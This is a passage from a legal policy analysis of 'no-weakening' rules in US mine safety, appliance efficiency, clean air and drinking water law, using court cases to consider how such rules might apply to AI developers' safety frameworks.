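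The union lost the other part of its case, which concerned longwall mining, where a machine shears coal from a long face between two parallel tunnels. At the Wilberg Mine in Utah, 27 miners had died after a fire blocked one of the tunnels. An MSHA task force had recommended keeping a safe way out on the other side whenever people were present. The new rules instead required operators to plan how they would keep that route safe and what they would do if it became blocked. MSHA had no earlier roof-support standard for longwall mining, so § 811(a)(9) didn't apply, because a non-regression requirement only preserves protections that already exist. The court upheld the rules under ordinary review, noting that MSHA was dealing with escape routes separately.

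### Judging net effects

*Dole* did not settle how good MSHA's comparison had to be. The agency rewrote its ventilation rules for underground coal mines in 1992 and revised them in 1996, and the union argued that more than a dozen of the changes reduced protection. The D.C. Circuit rejected all of these arguments in *National Mining Association v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1997).

They agreed that the standard was strict and that MSHA must explain why it believes a new rule meets it. But they said a court should be "highly deferential" when it reviews the agency's conclusion, as in any other case.

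One change concerned what happens when a mine's main fan stops. Methane can then build up, and a spark can ignite it. The old rule required operators to cut the power immediately. The new one required this only if ventilation did not return within 15 minutes, and even then vehicles taking miners out could keep their power in areas that methane was unlikely to reach. The union thought it safer to cut the power and let the miners walk out. MSHA had concluded that the benefit of a fast evacuation outweighed the risk of ignition, and the court said it was "poorly positioned to second-guess" that judgement.

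Another change let operators inspect the fans weekly instead of daily if they used an automatic monitor that ran continuously. The union pointed out that a monitor can't detect a cracked housing or moisture around the electrical parts, and that regular visits discourage vandals. MSHA replied that the monitor gave more information about the fan's performance than a daily visit did, and that weekly visits would catch the other problems before they became serious. The court accepted MSHA's reasoning without asking either side for figures.

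Both compare net effects, which the court allowed MSHA to do even though § 811(a)(9) doesn't say whether a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. In practice, the court also put much of the burden on the union. Once MSHA had given a plausible reason, the judges looked for evidence against it and repeatedly noted that the union had offered none.

The ban on efficiency arguments also had limits. MSHA had stopped requiring the people who inspect a mine before each shift to look for violations of safety standards, though they still had to look for hazards. It argued that looking for violations could distract them from real dangers. The court accepted this argument because the change would make the inspection itself work better, whereas *Dole* had ruled out reducing safety to make mining cheaper or faster.

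The court also narrowed what counts as a baseline. In its policy manual, MSHA had told operators to record certain large changes in airflow, and the new rules contained no such duty. But the manual was not a mandatory standard, so § 811(a)(9) didn't protect its contents. The roof criteria in *Dole* were different because MSHA had adopted them as regulations after public comment and its managers had to apply them. The same distinction would leave an AI developer's internal practices, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, unprotected.

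### Inspecting a workplace before or during work

MSHA lost the next major case, *United Steel v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), which concerned metal and nonmetal mines, including stone quarries. Operators of these mines must have a competent person examine each workplace for dangerous conditions, and MSHA had changed the details of this requirement twice in fifteen months.

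| Version | When the examination takes place | What the record must describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | At any time during the shift | Only that the examination took place |
| 2017 | Before miners start work in the area | Every condition found that could harm miners |
| 2018 | Before miners start work, or as they start | Every such condition that the operator doesn't correct promptly |

The steelworkers' and mineworkers' unions challenged the 2018 version. On its face, the change in timing exposed miners to more risk. The Labor Department had made this point itself in 2017, when it defended the stricter rule in another court by arguing that a careful person doesn't climb halfway up a ladder before checking that it's sturdy.

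MSHA nevertheless claimed that miners would be just as safe under the 2018 rule, because operators would warn them of any danger before they were exposed to it. But the rule only required operators to warn miners promptly once someone had found a dangerous condition. If the examination took place while people were starting work, a miner could come across the danger first. MSHA replied that it had stated its intention in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule. The court answered that operators have to obey the rule, and a preamble has no legal force.

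The court also objected that MSHA had ignored its own earlier findings. In 2017 the agency had found that miners may be exposed to dangerous conditions if the examination happens after work begins. In 2018 it took the opposite view without explaining why, which an agency may not do under *Fox*. In 2017 MSHA had also wanted to reduce variation in when operators carried out examinations, to make miners safer. The 2018 rule restored some of that variation, which MSHA now described as flexibility that would help operators.

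The court rejected the change to the records mainly because MSHA had not compared the two versions of the rule. In 2017 MSHA had found that recording every dangerous condition, including those fixed at once, would help managers spot trends. In 2018 it acknowledged this benefit but said that exempting conditions fixed at once would yield "as much or more in safety benefits", because operators would fix problems promptly to avoid recording them. The court pointed out that the 2017 rule already required operators to act promptly. MSHA had to explain why the new rule's benefits were at least equal to those of the old one, but it had only asserted that they were.

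MSHA offered better arguments in court. It said that an examination during work might catch hazards that develop after an earlier check, and that longer records might overwhelm miners with information. As in the airbag case, the judges wouldn't consider arguments the agency hadn't relied on when it made the rule.

### The return of a three-day-old rule

MSHA asked the court to leave the 2018 rule in force while the agency improved its reasons. When deciding such requests, courts consider how likely the agency is to succeed in justifying the rule and how much disruption annulling it would cause. MSHA had said nothing useful about either, so the court annulled the rule and ordered the agency to reinstate the 2017 version.

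The reinstated rule had previously been in effect for only three days, in October 2017. MSHA had postponed it twice before then and postponed it again afterward. The court still used it as the baseline, without discussing how long it had been in force. If the court had instead compared the 2018 rule with what mines had been doing since 1979, the 2018 rule would have looked like an improvement, because it no longer let mines wait until the middle of a shift to do examinations.

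The choice of baseline matters when a company changes an AI commitment before it takes effect. Anthropic would have to justify its security change of May 2025 if a reviewer used the text as the baseline, as the court did, but might not have to if the reviewer used established practice.

The return of the 2017 rule also revived an older case by mining trade associations, which thought the rule too strict. They argued that MSHA should first have found a significant risk under the 1979 rule, as the general law on workplace safety requires for other industries. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against them in *National Mining Association v. United Steel Workers* (2021). It held that the Mine Act requires no such finding and saw no sign that the Act requires a cost-benefit analysis either. MSHA did have to show that the 2017 rule improved on the 1979 rule, and the court thought it plainly did.

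Together, the two courts' decisions make it easier to tighten a mine safety rule than to loosen one. MSHA can add a requirement without showing that the benefit exceeds the cost, but once the requirement exists, cost alone can't justify removing it. If MSHA adopts an expensive rule that makes miners only slightly safer, it will probably have to keep it unless it finds an equally protective substitute or Congress changes the law. Opponents of non-regression requirements fear the same lock-in for AI.

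### Judge Katsas's dissent

Gregory Katsas, one of the three judges in *United Steel*, agreed that MSHA had failed to justify the change in timing. But he would have upheld the change to the records, and he had good reasons.

Katsas thought MSHA had weighed real safety considerations. It had recognised that complete records help to reveal trends, but had weighed this against the incentive to fix problems quickly and the danger of filling the records with "minor housekeeping issues". Some commenters on the proposal had warned of alarm fatigue, where readers see so many warnings that they stop noticing them. Katsas also saw nothing odd about offering an incentive to do what the law already requires. An operator might fix a loose handrail faster if that meant less paperwork.

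Katsas's best argument was that the court had accepted the same kind of brief explanation in 1997 that it found inadequate in 2018. The 1997 decision upheld a very similar change, under which examiners no longer had to record fan defects corrected by the end of the shift. The union had objected that small recurring defects can lead to bigger ones. MSHA replied only that recording corrected defects served no safety purpose, and the court deferred. Katsas found three more examples in the same decision where MSHA's reasons were about as short.

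The majority answered first that the union in 1997 had disputed MSHA's factual conclusions and not the adequacy of its explanation, so the court had never ruled on whether the explanation was adequate. Katsas doubted this distinction, and it does seem weak, because MSHA's conclusion about safety was its explanation. The majority's second answer, which is more convincing, was that in 2018 MSHA had to address its own recent finding that complete records were useful, whereas in 1997 it had no such finding to address. Katsas replied that the agency had addressed it by acknowledging the benefit and explaining what outweighed it.

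The judges also disagreed about what MSHA meant by its remark about housekeeping issues. The majority took it as a point about paperwork because it appeared in a paragraph about the burden on operators. Katsas thought MSHA was adopting the commenters' worry about safety, since it had said it agreed with them and had concluded that the new rule was "as protective" as the old.

Neither side had much evidence about the records themselves. Mines had worked under the complete recording duty for only three days, too short to show whether it revealed any trends, and nobody had measured whether operators fix hazards faster when they can leave them out of the records. The judges disagreed about who should lose when the evidence is missing. Under the majority's approach, the agency loses if it has previously found the old safeguard useful and can't support its new claim, whereas under Katsas's it wins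 if it has honestly compared the relevant risks.

### MSHA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2025, MSHA proposed to relax or remove requirements in eighteen areas as part of the Trump administration's deregulation programme. Four of the proposals had become final by late July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *What MSHA's Deregulatory Push Means for Surface Mines* (2026). These four covered blacksmith shops, flame safety lamps, conveyor belts, and emission limits for diesel equipment in coal mines.

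MSHA defended these changes mainly by arguing that the old requirements no longer protected anyone. Safety+Health's *MSHA to end 'outdated' regulations on equipment and procedures* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that removing them "will not reduce the protections afforded to miners", which closely follows the wording of § 811(a)(9). AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reports, for example, that coal miners now use electric lamps and portable gas detectors instead of flame safety lamps, and that MSHA says the metal and nonmetal mines concerned no longer have active blacksmith shops.

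A non-regression requirement is easiest to satisfy when the deleted rules cover something mines no longer have. If no mine has a blacksmith shop, deleting the rules about them leaves miners as safe as before. MSHA thinks other regulations would cover the hazards if someone opened one later.

MSHA made a harder comparison in one of five more final rules it issued on 10 November 2026. It removed requirements for foam generators, which fight fires in underground coal mines, on the grounds that water systems had replaced them. Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor streamlines five mine safety rules* reports that MSHA found the water systems equally effective and easier to maintain. The finding of equal effectiveness matters most because, under *Dole*, easier maintenance would count only if it made the equipment more reliable, not just cheaper to run.

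Two other proposals have met more resistance. They would stop MSHA's district managers from adding their own requirements to a mine's roof control and ventilation plans. Critics worry that mines with unusual dangers would lose safeguards that the general rules don't require.

In its ventilation proposal, MSHA (2025) argues that managers never had the legal authority to add these requirements. It says that the Mine Act doesn't grant such broad power, that the Constitution reserves it for properly appointed officers, and that a manager who adds a requirement skips the public comment that rulemaking must include. In discussing these grounds, MSHA doesn't compare the protection miners would have with and without the managers' power. Most of the benefits it lists, such as fewer production delays and more domestic energy, are of the kind that *Dole* ruled out as a justification for less safety.

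MSHA's own estimate suggests that managers use the power often. The agency expects operators of about 215 underground coal mines to submit 774 new or revised ventilation plans a year, and assumes that managers require changes to half of them. Even if some of those changes are pointless, MSHA would need to explain what would replace any that protect miners.

MSHA could argue that an unlawful requirement can't be part of the baseline. That would avoid the comparison, so a court would first have to decide whether the requirement was unlawful. *Dole* gives the unions some support. The court quoted a Senate report saying that the Secretary of Labor must exercise independent judgement about a plan's contents, but it did not consider the constitutional objection that MSHA now raises. MSHA reopened the record for both proposals and held hearings on 15 and 16 September 2026 (*roof control and ventilation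 public hearings*, MSHA, 2026).

### The silica dust proposal

MSHA also wants to loosen its 2024 rule on silica dust, a cause of black lung disease. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) describes the proposal, which appeared on 10 November. The proposal would keep the limit of 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air, so comparing the limits alone would show no weakening. It would change how people find out that a mine has exceeded the limit and what happens next.

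The 2024 rule, which is now on hold, would make operators test for silica every quarter. The proposal would let them test as often as they thought necessary, and MSHA expects that some would stop testing for miners they consider unlikely to be exposed. The agency could fine a mine only if a sample taken by the agency itself was 21 per cent over the limit, so a mine could expose workers to about 60 micrograms without being fined. The proposal would also drop the 2024 rule's requirement that miners outside the coal industry have a medical examination when they start work.

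The Labor Department says that the changes would "better protect the nation's miners". MSHA allows the 21 per cent margin to account for measurement error, and it argues that operators have the experience to decide how often to test. It also estimates that less testing and fewer examinations would save the industry $28.7 million a year, but under *Dole* that saving can't make up for any loss of protection. *United Steel* would also require MSHA to address any findings it made in 2024 about the value of regular testing. WKMS's *High rates of black lung disease have coal miner advocates demanding action* (2026) reports a projected black lung rate of 32.5 per cent among miners in central Appalachia with at least 25 years underground.

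The suspension of the 2024 rule may put the baseline in dispute. Mining companies challenged the rule, courts suspended enforcement, and MSHA asked for the suspension to continue while it worked on a replacement. A mining company could argue that a suspended rule protects nobody. *United Steel* suggests that this argument would fail, since the court there used as its baseline a rule that had operated for three days. But if a court strikes down the 2024 rule before MSHA replaces it, the baseline would presumably be the older limit, which was twice as high, and almost any replacement would look like an improvement.

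Because of the suspension, MSHA also hasn't had to prove anything so far. In April 2026 MSHA indefinitely postponed related changes to its standards for metal and nonmetal mines, citing the court's order. It isn't clear that § 811(a)(9) applies to a postponement, which doesn't replace one standard with another, but miners lose the protection while it lasts. The EU's delay of its rules on high-risk AI raises the same problem.

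No court seems to have ruled yet on whether any of the changes from 2025 and 2026 meet the no-less-protection standard.

### What the standard demands in practice

The D.C. Circuit has required MSHA to explain how the old rule protected miners and to give a safety reason for believing that the new one protects them equally well. If the agency's earlier findings contradict that reason, it has to explain why it no longer accepts them. The text of the new rule also has to contain the protection MSHA claims for it. The court has never required the agency to measure safety before and after a change.

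Much of this overlaps with the ordinary duty of reasoned explanation. Courts would fault any agency for relying on a duty that its rule doesn't contain, or for silently contradicting its own findings. The main difference is that the Mine Act limits which reasons count. In the airbag case, the highway safety agency could at least argue that passive restraints cost too much for an uncertain benefit. An ordinary agency in MSHA's position could have said in 2018 that more flexible inspections were worth a small increase in risk. The Mine Act ruled out that argument, so MSHA had to claim that risk would not increase, and it couldn't support the claim.

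How strict the test is depends largely on how much courts defer to the agency. The union won in 1989, when MSHA had made no comparison, and in 2019, when the comparison contradicted what the agency had said two years before. It lost on every change in 1997, when MSHA had given short but plausible reasons and had fewer contrary findings to explain. A careful agency can therefore get many changes through. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but this probably won't make the test stricter, because judgements about net safety are mainly factual.

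MSHA lost in 2019 partly because it had carefully explained in 2017 why the stricter rule was needed, and the unions could use that explanation against it. An AI company subject to the same test would therefore have a reason to publish little about why it adopted a safeguard, unless the law also required it to explain each new safeguard when introducing it.

Deference is also harder to justify for a company than for MSHA. The judges deferred to MSHA because it knew more about mines than they did and because Congress had told it to protect miners. An AI developer knows more about its models than any outsider, but it also profits when it relaxes a safeguard. If reviewers deferred to the developer as the court deferred to MSHA in 1997, it could satisfy the test by writing a few plausible sentences about each change. If they didn't defer, they would have to compare the safeguards themselves,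 which the judges in *Dole* had refused to do even for roof bolts.

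## Bars on weakening in environmental and energy law

Mine safety regulators usually had to compare practices that nobody had measured, such as daily and weekly inspections. Other US laws forbid agencies to weaken standards that consist mostly of numbers, such as the minimum efficiency of an air conditioner or the maximum amount of a chemical in drinking water. Numbers make comparison easier, but they haven't ended disputes. Agencies that wanted looser standards have mostly argued that the bar on weakening didn't apply, either because the old standard hadn't yet taken effect, because the bar didn't cover the measure they were dropping, or because the old standard had been unlawful from the start.

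### A standard that nobody had to meet yet

Congress began regulating the energy use of home appliances in 1975, after the 1973 oil embargo. Ten years later, the Department of Energy (DOE) still had no standards. In 1987 Congress wrote the first standards into the statute, gave DOE deadlines for reviewing them, and added a bar on weakening them, now 42 U.S.C. § 6295(o)(1). Under that provision, as quoted in *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, DOE "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a product or lowers its minimum efficiency.

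The seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER) of a central air conditioner is the cooling it provides over a season for each unit of electricity it uses. Congress set the minimum SEER at 10 for systems with separate indoor and outdoor parts and 9.7 for single-package systems. On 22 January 2001, DOE published a final rule raising both minimums to 13. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply.

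The new Bush administration wanted a lower minimum. The rule's new text was due to enter the Code of Federal Regulations on 21 February 2001, its formal effective date. On 2 February, DOE postponed that date to 23 April. In April it suspended the date indefinitely, after a manufacturers' association asked it to reconsider. In May 2002 it withdrew the rule and set the minimum at 12. Environmental and consumer groups and ten states sued.

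For the same cooling, a SEER 12 unit uses about 17 per cent less electricity than a SEER 10 unit but 8 per cent more than a SEER 13 unit. DOE's SEER 12 standard was therefore stricter than the SEER 10 standard manufacturers were meeting but weaker than the SEER 13 standard DOE had published, and the case depended on which of those two was the baseline.

DOE argued that the bar applied only after the formal effective date had passed and DOE had finished any reconsideration requested in time. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit rejected this argument and held that the bar applies once DOE publishes a final standard.

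The bar doesn't specify when it begins to apply, so the judges looked at the provisions around it. Congress had given DOE deadlines for publishing standards, made publication the last step in writing a standard, and counted manufacturers' minimum preparation time from the publication date. The judges concluded that a published standard is already the required minimum, even if nobody has to meet it for years.

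They also considered what would happen if the bar took effect later. If it began only when manufacturers had to comply, DOE could have rescinded a heating standard published in 1994 at its next scheduled review in 2001, because manufacturers did not have to comply until 2002. Under DOE's own reading, the department controlled both events that would trigger the bar, so it could avoid the bar forever by suspending the effective date or starting another reconsideration.

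DOE would have lost even on its own reading, because it had postponed the effective date without inviting public comment. DOE claimed an emergency because the date was only weeks away, but the court answered that DOE had created the urgency itself and that the only imminent event was a law limiting its discretion. The first postponement was therefore invalid, and the rule had taken effect on 21 February 2001, more than a year before DOE replaced it.

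DOE and the manufacturers decided not to appeal, according to BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004). The US Energy Information Administration's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* describes the restored standard as a 30 per cent increase in efficiency.

In the mine case, the court used a rule that had operated for only three days. *Abraham* goes further, because no manufacturer had ever had to meet the SEER 13 standard. The judges also remarked that changing a standard's effective date can amount to amending or rescinding it. They said this while deciding which court should hear the case, so they didn't settle whether every delay is a regression. But the remark supports treating the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties as a weakening, even though the AI Act's own non-regression clauses don't bind the legislature that postponed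 them.

A bar on weakening that applies from the day of publication would be harsher on an AI company than it was on DOE. Before publishing the SEER 13 standard, DOE had held a workshop, published two rounds of proposals and taken comments for more than two years. The law also required it to find the standard technologically feasible and economically justified. When Anthropic published plans for protecting future models from state-backed thieves, it hadn't established that it could do so. If such plans became baselines on publication, companies would need a similar way to test feasibility first, or they would publish fewer plans.

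### Correcting a published mistake

DOE complained that if it lost, anyone who thought a standard too strict could only challenge it in court. The Second Circuit replied that Congress had intended this. The manufacturers' association already had a challenge to the SEER 13 standard pending in another appeals court, and the Second Circuit assumed for the purposes of its ruling that the standard was valid. The bar therefore stopped DOE from lowering a standard it had come to dislike, while courts could still annul an unlawful one.

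Congress can also remove the bar. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* describes options that would let DOE consider revoking a standard during its periodic reviews. Members introduced bills containing some of the options it discusses in three successive Congresses, including the one elected in 2024.

The appliance law offers some evidence on whether a bar on weakening standards discourages new ones. DOE was supposed to decide on new air-conditioner standards by January 1994 but took until 2001. The bar may have contributed, because a department that can't weaken a standard later has a reason to delay setting it. But DOE had also missed deadlines before the bar existed, and Congress imposed a moratorium on new appliance standards in 1995. When DOE finally acted, it set the minimum efficiency rating for ordinary air conditioners at 13, higher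 than the 12 it had proposed a few months earlier.

Congress had also set deadlines for DOE's decisions and let citizens sue if DOE missed them, which made it harder for the agency to avoid the bar by doing nothing. California's SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to have a safety framework, so they couldn't avoid a bar on weakening by having none, although they could still publish one with little in it.

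### Measures without numbers

The Clean Air Act bars weakening the measures used to reach a numerical target. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets maximum levels for pollutants such as ozone, and states adopt plans to meet them. Congress originally gave states much discretion over these plans, but the number of areas with too much ozone rose from 70 to 90 in the late 1980s. In 1990 Congress therefore prescribed specific measures and sorted polluted areas into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme. Areas with worse air got more time to meet the limits but had to take more measures.

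In 1997 EPA replaced its ozone standard of 0.12 parts per million over one hour with a slightly stricter one of 0.08 over eight hours. In 2004 it decided to revoke the old standard and classify areas again under the new one. Because the air had improved since 1990, many areas would move to a lower class with weaker obligations despite the stricter standard.

Section 172(e) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA, when it relaxes an air quality standard, to provide for controls "not less stringent" than those that applied before. EPA had tightened the standard, so the section did not literally apply. But the agency reasoned that if Congress wanted to preserve controls when EPA loosened a standard, it would also want to preserve them when EPA tightened one. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reasoning in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

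Baton Rouge, Louisiana, was 0.002 parts per million over the limit at its 1999 deadline and moved from the Serious class to Severe. Before it had adopted all the measures required of a Severe area, EPA's new system reclassified it as Marginal. The local chamber of commerce argued that the city now had to meet only the Marginal requirements. The judges called it "counterintuitive" to claim that a stricter standard entitled the city to weaker rules, and held that it still had to adopt the outstanding measures.

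EPA, however, let states drop four measures, partly because they didn't fit its definition of a control as a mandatory measure with a quantifiable effect that can be used in a model to show how an area will reach the standard. The court held that anything "designed to constrain ozone levels" is a control, and restored all four.

| Measure | What it does | EPA's reason for dropping it | The court's answer |
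|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for new and expanded plants | Requires low emissions and larger cuts elsewhere to offset any increase | It doesn't produce a reduction that anyone can quantify in advance | EPA never claimed that ozone levels would stay the same without it |
| Penalty fees | Charges major polluters if a Severe or Extreme area misses its deadline | No fees were due before EPA changed the system | The prospect of fees was meant to influence conduct before the deadline |
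| Contingency plans | Adds measures if an area falls behind | Nothing had triggered them yet | Whether anything had triggered them is irrelevant |
| Vehicle emission budgets | Limits the emissions that local transport plans may cause | Applying two ozone standards at once would be burdensome and confusing | EPA must keep measures even for an outdated standard |

The judges' argument about the fees also explains why a baseline has to include duties that are not yet due. Otherwise, EPA could change the standard shortly before each deadline, and a state could miss every target without its polluters ever paying the fees.

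A pause commitment in an AI company's safety framework works much like a contingency plan, because it may influence the company's preparations long before it requires a pause. Under the approach in *South Coast*, such a commitment would be part of the baseline even if the company had never had to pause. GovAI found that Anthropic didn't lower any existing mitigation in February 2026, but under this approach that finding would not be enough to show that the revision met a non-regression requirement.

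Under *South Coast*, a bar on weakening can also protect a safeguard whose effect has not been measured. That is useful for AI, where few safeguards have a measured effect. But the court only had to decide whether states could delete the measures, so it did not address the hardest part of the comparison, which is whether a different measure would have reduced ozone by as much.

The D.C. Circuit (2007) found no merit in the challenges to its interpretation of the bar when it ruled on requests to rehear the case. In another case, the D.C. Circuit (2009) held that EPA had violated the bar again in the second part of its rules for the new ozone standard.

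This protection can also preserve unnecessary measures. The court accepted that EPA couldn't release states from their obligations even if the original requirements had proved too strict and unnecessary for public health. An area that met the standard could at most move a measure into its contingency plan. The judges added that contingency measures would still apply at the old threshold of 0.12 parts per million even if EPA found that 100 parts per million was acceptable. Under this interpretation, the Clean Air Act comes close to a freeze, which even Prieur doesn't want.

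### A baseline defined by health

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, a revised drinking water standard must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons" (quoted in LaMotte, 2026, *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration*). This protects a result, people's health, instead of a list of measures. On its face, it would let EPA raise the limit for a chemical that proved less dangerous than expected, because nobody's health would suffer. It also requires someone to judge how changing a limit would affect health.

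EPA has been trying since 2025 to withdraw some limits on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals linked to cancer and other diseases. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, describes the rule EPA adopted in April 2024. The rule limited PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each, and PFHxS, PFNA and GenX to 10 parts per trillion each. It also covered mixtures of PFHxS, PFNA, GenX and a sixth chemical, PFBS, so water could fail because of the combination even if each chemical was within its own limit.

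EPA wants to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but rescind everything for the other four chemicals. It argues mainly that the previous administration broke the law when it regulated them, not that they are harmless. Under the Act, EPA has to decide whether to regulate a chemical before deciding how. For these four, it proposed the decision and the limits at the same time, so people had to comment on the limits before seeing EPA's final reasons for regulating.

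It isn't clear that the old limits can serve as a baseline if they are unlawful. In *EPA’s Effort to Pull Back PFAS Limits Spurs Statutory Tug of War*, Rizzuto reports the chemical manufacturers' argument that Congress may stop an agency from using a reassessment of the facts to revise a rule, but that binding the agency to a rule "that was invalid in the first place" would be quite different. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group defending the limits in court, disagrees. NRDC's *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead* says that the Act prevents EPA from simply repealing or weakening a drinking water standard.

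*Abraham* stopped an agency from withdrawing a published standard on its own authority, but left open the possibility of a court annulling it. EPA has tried both approaches. Water utilities and manufacturers had already challenged the 2024 rule in the D.C. Circuit, and in September 2025 EPA asked the judges to annul the parts it no longer wanted. If they had agreed, EPA wouldn't have needed to revise the rule or show that people's health was equally protected.

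On 21 January 2026 the court refused EPA's request to drop the drinking water limits for four PFAS chemicals, because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026)). EPA then asked the court to separate the claims about those chemicals and put them on hold while the agency rescinded the limits itself. The court refused that request in March without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Motion to Sever Four PFAS Limits From Lawsuit* (2026).

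EPA proposed the rescission anyway on 18 May 2026, and also proposed giving some water systems two more years to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. It took comments until 20 July, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 18 September (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*). By 21 November EPA had finalised neither proposal, so the 2024 requirements remained unchanged. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

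At the hearing, the judges repeatedly asked how the procedural mistake had harmed the challengers, who had still been able to comment. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* reports that EPA admitted the mistake for certain chemicals and said it had given up the defence that the mistake did not harm the rulemaking. The judges questioned whether EPA was allowed to give up that defence. According to the article, the limits for PFOA and PFOS will probably survive, but the others are less certain to.

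EPA's concessions show a weakness in any bar that exempts invalid rules. A rule's author normally defends it in court, but an author who wants to escape the rule has a reason to defend it badly or agree with its challengers. In this case, NRDC and other groups had joined the litigation and opposed EPA's request to annul the limits (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid To Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule*). An AI company could describe an old promise as a drafting error, and outsiders would need some way to defend the promise as written.

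If the court annuls the four limits, the bar probably won't restore them, and EPA could compare any later rule with no federal limit at all. If the court upholds them, EPA will find it much harder to explain how it can rescind them.

EPA does have an argument about health. It plans to reconsider the four chemicals and says this could lead to "more stringent requirements", according to The New Lede's *EPA walks back PFAS drinking water protections*. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that courts would throw out the old limits anyway, so starting again now would save years. If he is right, people might lose little protection and get a lawful rule sooner. But his argument depends on predicting the decision of a court that had twice declined to remove the limits from the case early. EPA also hasn't committed to a stricter rule or to any particular limits, and the possibility of a stricter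 rule doesn't show that people will be equally safe while they wait for it.

### Can a public interest excuse a reduction?

As courts have applied them or their defenders read them, none of these three American laws lets an agency accept a real loss because a change would serve some other public interest. Under the appliance law, DOE must consider whether a new standard is economically justified before adopting it. Once DOE has published the standard, it can't weaken it because it has come to think the cost is too high.

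In *South Coast*, EPA's reasons included giving states more flexibility and sparing them the burden of two sets of requirements. The judges replied that the protection in § 172(e) doesn't depend on what EPA considers expedient.

A bar on weakening that allows no exceptions can burden people who didn't cause the problem. Two associations of water utilities sued over the PFAS rule partly because they thought polluters, rather than utilities and their customers, should pay to clean the water. A small town might reasonably want more time to pay for treatment. EPA's proposed extension would help, but an NRDC official told LaMotte that the law allows at most five years for compliance and that EPA had already granted all five in 2024.

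Some European legal systems deal with such conflicts openly. Belgium's standstill doctrine forbids a significant reduction in protection unless the general interest justifies it. Hungary's exception is narrower, because the reduction must be strictly necessary. Under either approach, a government could admit that a delay would leave some people drinking contaminated water for longer, and defend it on the ground that some towns can't yet afford treatment. It would then have less reason to attack the old rule's validity or hide the loss of protection.

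For AI, an exception for the general interest could easily become too wide. Every leading developer could make Anthropic's general-interest argument that a unilateral pause might leave the world less safe. An exception modelled on Hungary's would at least require a developer to explain why a smaller reduction wouldn't be enough. The Belgian threshold would also allow a series of small reductions, unless reviewers counted them together.

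### What a number settles

When the old and new rules use the same measure, a numerical baseline shows the direction and size of a change. In *Abraham*, the reduction from 13 to 12 was clear without expert evidence. In the mine cases, however, the parties argued at length about whether a change had reduced protection at all.

Old and new standards are harder to compare when the measure changes too. An ozone level of 0.08 over eight hours is not directly comparable to one of 0.12 over a single hour, but EPA had found that 0.09 over eight hours would generally have continued the old level of protection. The court used this figure to decide which areas had to remain under the detailed measures that Congress had prescribed in 1990. EPA's rule would have put 76 of the 122 areas with too much ozone, including some with levels above 0.09, under a more flexible regime.

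Even that conversion was approximate. The oil industry submitted data suggesting that eight-hour ozone levels had fallen only half as fast as one-hour levels over twenty years. EPA disputed the method and said the earlier programmes hadn't necessarily aimed to reduce eight-hour levels at a set rate. Two limits can therefore give similar protection when an agency adopts them, even if one is harder to meet than the other.

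Comparing only numerical limits can also miss a loss of protection. EPA's proposed extension would keep the drinking water limits for PFOA and PFOS at 4 parts per trillion but let some water systems exceed them until 2031 instead of 2029.

The same difficulties would arise if an AI company changed a numerical threshold in its safety framework. If Magic replaced LiveCodeBench, the programming test that triggers its evaluations, someone would have to work out which score on the new test matched 50 per cent on the old one, as EPA did for ozone.

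## Comparing unlike safeguards without a common measure

EPA could convert one ozone limit into another because both applied to the same pollutant. No such conversion is possible when a mine replaces a fire barrier with an alarm, because a barrier keeps smoke away from people and an alarm warns them to leave. Regulators of mines, nuclear plants, railways and aviation have still compared such safeguards for decades, though they rarely produce a single figure for protection. They identify the danger that the old safeguard addressed, look for evidence on how well the new one deals with it, and check what else the change would do.

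### The Emerald mine

An underground coal mine usually has three or more tunnels, called entries, leading in from the surface. One holds the conveyor belt that carries the coal out, and the belt is among the mine's main sources of friction, dust and flame. The Mine Act therefore prohibited newer mines from ventilating the places where miners work with air from the belt entry. The Emerald No. 1 mine complied partly with a canvas barrier between the belt entry and the coal face, where miners dig.

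In 1982 the mine's operator asked MSHA for an exemption so it could remove the barrier, which it believed was harming ventilation, and send belt air to the face. In exchange, it would install carbon monoxide detectors throughout the mine, which would warn miners of a developing fire sooner than ordinary heat sensors. The United Mine Workers objected that miners had two protections, the barrier and fire detection, and that the operator was replacing one kind of detector with another while removing the barrier.

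The no-less-protection standard governs MSHA's general rules, but a neighbouring clause, 30 U.S.C. § 811(c), covers exemptions for a single mine. MSHA can grant an exemption if another method of achieving the rule's "result" will always guarantee miners at least "the same measure of protection". The Assistant Secretary of Labor for mine safety approved Emerald's request for an exemption. In 1987 a court made him reconsider because he hadn't explained what the clause required. He approved the request again, and the union challenged that second approval in the D.C. Circuit's *United Mine Workers of America v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1990).

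### The two-step test

The union sometimes argued that the "result" of the belt-air rule was a physical defence against fast-spreading fires. On that reading, only another barrier could replace that defence, and MSHA could grant almost no exemptions. At the other extreme, "result" could mean only the mine's total safety. An operator could then weaken its fire protection and make up for it by preventing more roof falls, for example.

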